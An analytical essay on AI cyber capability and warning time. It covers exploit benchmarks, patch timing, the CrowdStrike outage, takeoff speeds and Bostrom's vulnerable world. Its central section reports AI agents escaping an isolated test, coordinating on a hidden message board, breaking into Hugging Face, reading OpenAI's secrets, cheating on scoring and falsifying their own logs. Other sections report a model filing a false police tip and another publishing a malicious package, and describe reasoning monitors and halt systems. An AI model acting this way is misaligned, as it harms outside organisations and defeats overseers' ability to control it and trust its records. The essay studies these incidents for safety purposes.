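For exploits, the research group Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because scores on the older tests were already so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher.

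The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

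Fewer false alarms save time for the experts who must check each report before anyone writes a patch. Early users told Axios in May that people still had to direct the models and check their findings (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Zero Energy suggests that attackers need less of this help than defenders do. An attacker whose exploit fails loses a few dollars and tries another, while a company that installs a faulty patch may halt its own operations.

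### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic reported the best-documented early case in November 2025. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model had done 80% to 90% of the work, and people had stepped in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The model sometimes produced login details that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

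For most of 2026, defenders expected a wave of AI-accelerated attacks that did not come. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there was no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*).

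Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to a set of programs that let a model run an attack by itself. Security testers had built them to probe their clients' networks. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and states use it.

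The two November statements can both be true, because the attackers in these incidents used no new weaknesses. Such incidents could become more common without any increase in the exploitation of newly found flaws. The NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, which is consistent with Irregular's scores, but warned that future tools might be quieter. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

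As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a worm that spread widely while an AI model steered it. The npm worms follow fixed instructions. Mandiant has found malicious programs that query a language model while they run, mainly to avoid detection, but it doesn't describe them as spreading by themselves. One obstacle is that large models need powerful computers, which most victims don't have. A worm could instead use an AI company's service, but the company could then cut off the accounts behind it, which would stop every copy at once.

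An AI-steered worm would also spread slowly compared with the Slammer worm of 2003. If each infected network took 15.4 hours to infect one more, the number of infected networks would double every 15.4 hours, about 6,500 times Slammer's initial doubling time. Defenders would find the AI-steered worm harder to filter, though, because the model could use a different flaw on each network.

An attacker with money has less need for a worm. Attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy in parallel would cost about $168,000 at the median price, and half of the attacks would be finished in 15.4 hours. Defenders would have no small early outbreak to notice, because the campaign wouldn't have to spread from a single case. People guarding real networks would presumably stop many of the attacks, and an AI company might notice so much suspicious use of its model, unless the attackers ran their own copy.

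### How a patch can help attackers

Releasing a patch protects owners who install it quickly but puts slower owners at greater risk. Before the release, perhaps only a few people know that the flaw exists. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which part the patch changed, and so where the flaw is. Breeden warned in her June speech that attackers can work out the flaw in this way if owners are slow to install the patch.

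AI makes this problem worse. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, so they only have to write the exploit, and Epoch found that AI has improved most clearly at writing exploits. Software makers are also releasing far more patches. According to the NCSC, the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026.

The Qualys records show what a faster attacker would gain. They cover 527.3 million instances in 2025, each of them one flaw in one place where an owner had to repair it. Owners had repaired 12.1% of these before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, so 87.9% were open on the day of the listing. After 28 days 35% were open, and about 9% seem likely to stay open indefinitely. If owners repair the rest at a steady rate, the share S still open after t days is

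S(t) = 0.09 + 0.789 × e^(−0.0397t)

The rate of 0.0397 per day is the value that makes S(28) equal 35%.

| Days after the listing when an attacker has a working exploit | Share still open | Instances still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 447 million |
| 7 | 69% | 363 million |
| 14 | 54% | 286 million |
| 28 | 35% | 184 million |

An attacker who is ready after one week instead of four finds almost twice as many targets, even if owners patch at the same speed. To cancel that advantage, owners would have to patch four times as fast, cutting the share still unpatched to 35% in seven days instead of 28. By comparison, slower patching in 2025 than in 2024 raised the share still unpatched at day 28 by about a third, from 27% to 35%.

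The calculation has some weak points. The share on days 1, 7 and 14 depends on the assumed steady rate, and attackers can't reach every open instance from outside. Somebody is already exploiting a flaw by the time CISA lists it, so the table applies to the second and later groups of attackers. Those groups matter a great deal because the first may be spies with a few targets. The records come from organisations that use Qualys's software to find flaws, and others may well be slower to fix them.

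Owners repaired more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number to repair had grown more than sevenfold in four years. Verizon's researchers suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people sort the flaws, approve each change and wait for a quiet hour to install it. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys sells such products, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the trend in the records supports it. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time as the most common way for attackers to get in, and Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI.

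### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Daybreak, for approved security users.

Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Participants in the programme are not neutral judges of it, but the rise in published flaws suggests that they found many.

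A head start of this kind lasts until attackers get a comparable model. When that happens probably depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which no company can withdraw or monitor. Breeden estimated that they lag the best closed models by perhaps four to eight months. Counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early December 2026. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September falls within that period, and the NCSC attributes it partly to "cheap, capable open models". But the timing is weak evidence that attackers already have an equivalent, since attacks on known weaknesses don't require a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

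The head start could also end sooner. Attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards on a closed model or buy access from illegal resellers. A rival company may also release an equally capable model on different terms, which Anthropic can't control.

Four months is enough time to protect many organisations, but only if patches come out early in the period. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for a full repair, so a software maker would have to find a flaw and release its patch within about 11 weeks of getting the model for even half of organisations to be protected in time. AI has shortened the search for flaws from months to days in some cases, but owners still take as many weeks to install patches as before.

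The people who receive reports of flaws are struggling too. *Security Stagflation*, published by CIS, a non-profit group that sets security standards, reports that some programmes that invited outsiders to report flaws, including curl's, have closed because of the backlog. For volunteers who maintain widely used software, a model that finds ten times as many flaws may mostly lengthen the queue, unless it also writes repairs they can trust.

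Defenders might respond by letting AI detect intruders and cut them off without waiting for a person. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI will help attackers more for now. A model defending a company can do serious damage by mistake, for example by disconnecting a hospital's records. As with missile warning, the harm a false alarm would cause should determine how much a machine may do alone. Isolating one office laptop for ten minutes does little harm, so a company could safely automate that step well before it let software shut down a whole network.

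### The CrowdStrike outage and hasty updates

Automatic updates can shorten the time to install a patch because the software maker can reach every machine within hours, but a faulty update would reach them just as quickly.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows security software an automatic update, a data file meant to help it recognise new attacks. An error in the file made the machines crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

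Withdrawing the file was a system-wide fix that worked as soon as CrowdStrike applied it, but it didn't restore the machines that had already crashed. Many of those needed someone to repair them by hand, and most of the harm happened in the hours and days this took. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover data files, which went to everyone at once.

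A maker can limit such accidents by sending each update to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour or two before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases after the outage. As with package aging, waiting becomes more dangerous if AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner. If attackers need only a few hours, makers will have to choose between risking a widespread crash and leaving machines open to attack, a choice they can mostly avoid now.

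KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Taking systems off the internet protects them before an attack starts. An attacker on the internet can't directly reach a disconnected machine, whatever flaws it has, so its owner has time to see whether a patch causes trouble elsewhere before installing it.

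Breeden expects some attacks and some bad updates to get through, and wants banks to prepare for several firms failing at once. She asked whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. One bank could also take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukraine arranged in 2022 through its Power Banking programme. These preparations are expensive, but they would work equally well after an attack or a faulty patch, and staff could begin using them before anyone knew which had happened.

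## AI systems that act outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it meant each agent to work alone on an isolated system without internet access. (An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.)

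The break-in is unusually useful for studying warning time because the company that ran the agents, the company they attacked and an outside evaluator have published accounts of it. OpenAI took days to recognise what was happening and hours to begin stopping it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were mainly looking for clues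 about how the test was scored. They gained nothing from the attack, because they already had answers that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted.

Most of the times in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time when most of the agents stopped comes from METR, and the time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

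| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Agents write a file to a shared system meant only to supply them with software |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents get unauthorised internet access through the shared system |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, two days after OpenAI rebuilt that system |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first confidential data from Hugging Face |
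| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
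| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the main model involved |

If the process began when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the limit was the first theft of data from another company, the window was about 76 hours. The detection lag, up to the alert on 19 July, was 276 hours, so the warning time was negative, with the alert coming more than eight days after the theft. The response time, from the alert until OpenAI began stopping the tests, was five hours and 34 minutes. If the process instead began with the first message in May, the detection lag was 68 days rather than 11 and a half.

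OpenAI can now stop its models much faster. Its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If that system had existed in July and someone had given the order as soon as the alert arrived, the time from the agents' first internet access to the halt would have fallen by 2%, from about 281.5 hours to 276. The break-in at Hugging Face would still have ended six days before the halt.

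Although the 35-second halt would have been useless against another harm that day, it would have helped OpenAI itself. At 14:43 on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, the agents were inside the company's systems reading 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that afternoon.

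The 35 seconds also start only when someone orders the shutdown, and someone must first know which jobs to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another copy running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Three earlier chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem well before 19 July.

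| Date | What staff noticed | What followed | Relative to the first theft from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The tests and training continued | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
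| 5 July | Agents had taken over the shared system as administrators | OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July | Five days before |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests | Eight days after |

Any of the first three signals could have led to a halt in time, even if OpenAI had moved no faster than it did on 19 July. The sensors had worked. On 27 June, responders saw the activity and identified its source, but did not judge it dangerous enough to interrupt a test. On 5 July, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

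It is hard to say when OpenAI recognised the threat, because different people in the company knew different things. Someone who can order a halt has to understand the danger before the company can stop the harm. These dates also come from OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but their remit did not include OpenAI's detection and response.

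### Developer, victim and outsiders

Only OpenAI could stop the agents, but Hugging Face shut them out of its own systems within about 58 hours of the first theft, nearly six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise.

Hugging Face's response was still too slow to prevent serious access. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to noze, several security systems raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed, so nobody connected them. The most serious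 activity happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face was also lucky. The eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, a day and a half before the last recorded action. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, since so many stopped at once. If they had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger and better organised attack while it was working out what had happened.

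The agents' speed came partly from sharing what they found. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. After one agent showed it could extract files from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Because participation jumped rather than doubling steadily, a responder who had measured the growth on 10 July would have badly underestimated what was coming.

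Outside companies could cut off some of the agents' routes. The agents' base for the attack was a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out of it. Outside companies could also hinder the response unintentionally. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours work they would have expected to take days.

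Neither company could understand the incident from its own information. Hugging Face could see an attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two compared their information.

### A false tip to the police

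One of the incidents Anthropic reported in October was far less serious but took much longer to become known. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The police described this as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called it unacceptable.

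No halt system could have prevented this, because the model's act was complete as soon as it submitted the form. Recognizing the false tip quickly would still have mattered to the police, who might have spent those weeks investigating it. But the tip had been marked as spam before anyone knew that an AI model had written it, which kept it from misleading detectives. To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

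In another of Anthropic's cases, an outsider's automatic defence was the first to respond. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python code. A security company installed it during a routine malware check, and the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's software removed the package automatically, according to Virtualization Review (2026). As with the npm worms, removing the package did not revoke the credentials already stolen.

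Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and reasoned that, if so, publishing the package would be a real attack. It concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because its clock gave the year as 2026. A developer therefore can't count on a model to stop itself if the model can be wrong about whether its environment is real, even if it recognises what would make an action harmful.

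### Recognising it sooner

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, in which software reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even July's response, which took five and a half hours, would have been fast enough. OpenAI had no time to respond to the threat, but better recognition alone could have given it ample time.

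OpenAI made this estimate itself after studying the incident in detail, so the monitoring may do worse against an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The monitoring also depends on models writing down what they are doing in a form that a monitor can read. An alert does little good if the person who receives it decides, as on 27 June, that nothing needs to stop.

To deal with hesitation, OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. With the 35-second halt, the longest delay would be a little over half an hour, assuming somebody answers the alert. OpenAI is also building software to end tests when nobody answers. The 30-minute rule would probably have saved about five hours on 19 July. It might have changed nothing on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation for the alert that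 they thought was harmless.

Anthropic has automated the decision as well. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, to check for attempts to escape a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier detects an attempt, it stops it without waiting for a human. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so developers can make such a system far more sensitive than a missile warning system.

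Prevention would have been easier still. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It had left such protections off in July to measure the models' full capabilities. Leaving them off is reasonable only if the isolated system can contain the models, and the staff had evidence from late May that it could not.

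### If AI improves too fast for anyone to respond

The agents in the July incident took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's data, which gave people who were paying attention time to respond. A much more capable system might act too quickly for anyone to respond.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He calls the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a *takeoff*, and describes its speed with a simple relation:

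rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, meaning how much effort each further gain takes. While people do most of the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Let I be the system's ability, and suppose the effort is proportional to I:

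dI/dt = cI / R

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant, the system's ability doubles at a steady interval, as cases do in an unchecked epidemic. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the two cancel and ability grows by only the same amount in each period. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which of these cases is closest to the truth.

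Bostrom distinguished three speeds and drew different conclusions about what people could do in each.

| Takeoff | How long it lasts | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties and build new institutions. Better solutions would replace most of the preparations made beforehand. |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply institutions and systems that already exist, with little time to create new ones or solve hard problems of coordination. |
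| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing that they had not planned or programmed in advance. It could be over before anybody noticed anything unusual. |

He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. He also argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single project gets so far ahead that nobody else can oppose it. In that case, outsiders would lack both the time and the ability to respond.

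If the response to a fast takeoff needs a human decision, the takeoff must be prevented, because there would be too little time to respond after it starts. Suppose an AI's ability doubles steadily and people recognise the danger three doublings before the limit. This is only an illustration, since AI ability has no agreed unit. If ability doubles every year, people have three years, which is enough for some governments to pass a law. If it doubles every month, they have three months. A company could just about learn from one serious incident in that time, since OpenAI took 38 days from the halt on 19 July to publish its full account and its plan of reforms. If it doubles every hour, they have three hours, which is less time than OpenAI needed to begin stopping its tests.

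### Whether gradual progress would give warning

The main reply is that abilities rarely arrive all at once. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but still useful. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though on Bostrom's scale it would be moderate. If he is right, weaker systems should cause smaller incidents first, and people could learn from those.

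July's break-in fits that expectation fairly well. The agents did limited damage and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. When it published its account in late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It also made it compulsory to monitor its stronger models' written reasoning when they use tools in tests or training. These changes are expensive, and OpenAI probably would not have made them as quickly in response to an argument alone.

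But people can ignore warnings. The message board in May and the alert in June were both warning incidents, and neither stopped the tests. An attack on another company finally led OpenAI to change its practice, and by then that company had already made the break-in public. If each warning has to be more harmful than the last before anyone acts, the final one could come too close to the limit to be useful.

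AI systems could also conceal the evidence. The agents in July put considerable effort into falsifying the records of their own actions because they expected the scoring software to check them. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All the alterations it found were small tests and easy to spot. It saw no case of agents successfully rewriting old records, though it could not rule that out. Human investigators have to rely on the same records. There was so much to read that METR also had to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis, even though some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have.

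This weakens the reply more than simple neglect does. As AI systems gradually become more capable, they also get better at concealment, so incidents could become harder to see as they become more serious. Slow progress might then end in a sudden loss of control, for instance if agents kept hidden access to a developer's systems and used it to weaken the monitoring of later models.

Companies have their own reasons for keeping quiet about such incidents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. Still, several developers have disclosed incidents. Axios noted that in the weeks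 after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive and how fast it will improve after that. These questions are easily confused, but only the second is about takeoff.

In November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines Minimal AGI as AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least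 most of a decade away.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These views imply very different amounts of time to respond. On Patel's dates, AI would go from matching the best AI researchers to matching the best experts in everything in only a year or two, which is at most a moderate takeoff. If Legg is right about the first milestone and Erdil about full automation, more than a decade would separate the two. None of the three predicts that the change will take hours or days. But the most cautious of them gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is large enough to justify preparing for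 one.

The evidence from 2026 supports rapid progress more clearly than it supports a takeoff. Patel changed position in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, and the Zero Energy result showed rapid progress in hacking too. In both fields a computer can easily check success, so a model can make thousands of attempts. Much AI research instead depends on experiments that take weeks and occupy expensive computers. If those experiments set the pace, AI will become harder to improve as the easy improvements run out, and AI researchers who think a hundred times faster will speed up progress by much less than a hundred times. If models learn to get the same information from far fewer experiments, the need for experiments will do little to slow progress.

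Some developers of these systems take the faster possibility seriously. According to OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI will improve itself, calls for "extreme caution". The company also says it will work for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Slowing development would lengthen the doubling time, and therefore the warning time, even if nobody got better at recognising danger.

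## Whether threats that must be prevented require central control

If nobody can respond to a threat in time, people have to stop it from starting. Some conclude that an authority must be able to watch everyone and block every attempt, because a single success could be a catastrophe. This argument would justify powers that no democracy now gives its government.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Watching everyone is necessary only if a great many people could make an attempt. A central authority is necessary only if the people who control the key materials or the money won't agree to restrict them. A successful attempt is catastrophic only if existing defences fail to limit the harm.

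### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists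 abroad would have discovered the secret for themselves. It could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after the first cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve the worst disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

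He sees two general remedies. *Preventive policing* would let a state intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings as they arrive, and an officer who sees something suspicious can send police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. *Global governance* would deal with states that have reasons to use a dangerous technology themselves or that refuse to police their own citizens.

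Bostrom reserves the strongest measures for acts that must be prevented. In a much worse version of global warming, by contrast, emissions would still build up slowly, so governments could punish polluters afterwards, and it wouldn't matter if a few escaped punishment.

He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. States have failed for decades to get rid of most nuclear weapons, despite wide agreement about the danger, and a surveillance system would take many years to build. But a blogger might explain how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only days or hours to act. The warning-time test therefore applies to institutions too, and a government that needs ten years to build the means of prevention has to start before anyone can name the threat.

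### How many people could do it

The amount of policing required depends mostly on how many people are able to carry out the act. Let n be that number, w the share of them who try in a given year, and s the share of attempts that the police stop. If people act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − e^(−n × w × (1 − s))

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the penalty. Suppose one in every million people capable of it tries each year, a single success is a catastrophe, and the aim is to keep the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year.

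| People able to do it | Expected attempts a year | Share of attempts the police must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | None, since the risk is already 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.9% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

Only the cases in the lower rows require anything like universal surveillance. In the first row, the task is to keep the number of capable people from growing. The figures are rough because specialists may be more or less inclined to mass murder than other people. A 1% annual risk compounds to about 63% over a century.

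Even universal surveillance would have difficulty preventing the threats in the last row. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and the software recognises 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom expects that the public would accept locking up roughly 100 innocent people for every plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. But the software would still miss 80 plotters. With home-made nuclear bombs, they could destroy 80 cities, which would be horrifying but probably short of his threshold for devastation. One missed plotter would be enough to reach that threshold with a contagious agent that could kill billions.

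Surveillance therefore works best against weapons whose total harm depends on the number of attacks. It would have to be almost perfect against a weapon that copies itself, as Bostrom acknowledges. Surveillance could also increase the number of attempted attacks by radicalising some of the people being watched.

### Control through suppliers

Limiting how many people can do something dangerous usually intrudes on far fewer lives than watching everyone who could do it. Bostrom recommends such limits where possible. For example, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Bostrom also points out that a new technology is often hard to use for its first few years, so only people in certain laboratories can misuse it. Background checks on those people could allow time for other measures.

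Supplier control resembles the filtering of computer worms by a few dozen large internet providers, but it has to be more complete. The Code Red worm chose its targets at random, so each path the providers blocked slowed it down. A person who wants dangerous DNA can look for a company that doesn't check its orders. Even if 95 out of 100 companies checked, that person could buy from one of the other five.

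A law may therefore have to replace voluntary agreement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use existing text to close the gap its title describes. Such a law would put one industry under central control without requiring anyone to watch the public.

Controlling the ingredients fails if they are widely available, as glass and batteries are. The most advanced AI chips are hard to make and easy to count, a little like plutonium, but an open-weight model is more like glass, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

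### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but RAND's summary of *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

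Adamala and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little protection against a mirror bacterium. The natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. Doctors could perhaps treat some patients with drugs, but nobody could treat the world's wild plants and animals, or remove the bacteria from soil and water once they had spread. Adamala and colleagues therefore judged that countermeasures would probably not be enough, and they didn't want to rely on safety features built into the organism either.

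On that account, an established release would be an irreversible, prevent-only threat. But the research that could lead to it would take years, mostly in laboratories that depend on grants. Although there may be no time to respond after a release, there is plenty of time to stop the organism from being made, just as there is time to act when astronomers see an asteroid coming.

Adamala and colleagues asked for restraint at that earlier stage. Unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe, they said, research aimed at creating it should be off limits, and funders should declare that they would not pay for such research. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could be useful as medicines.

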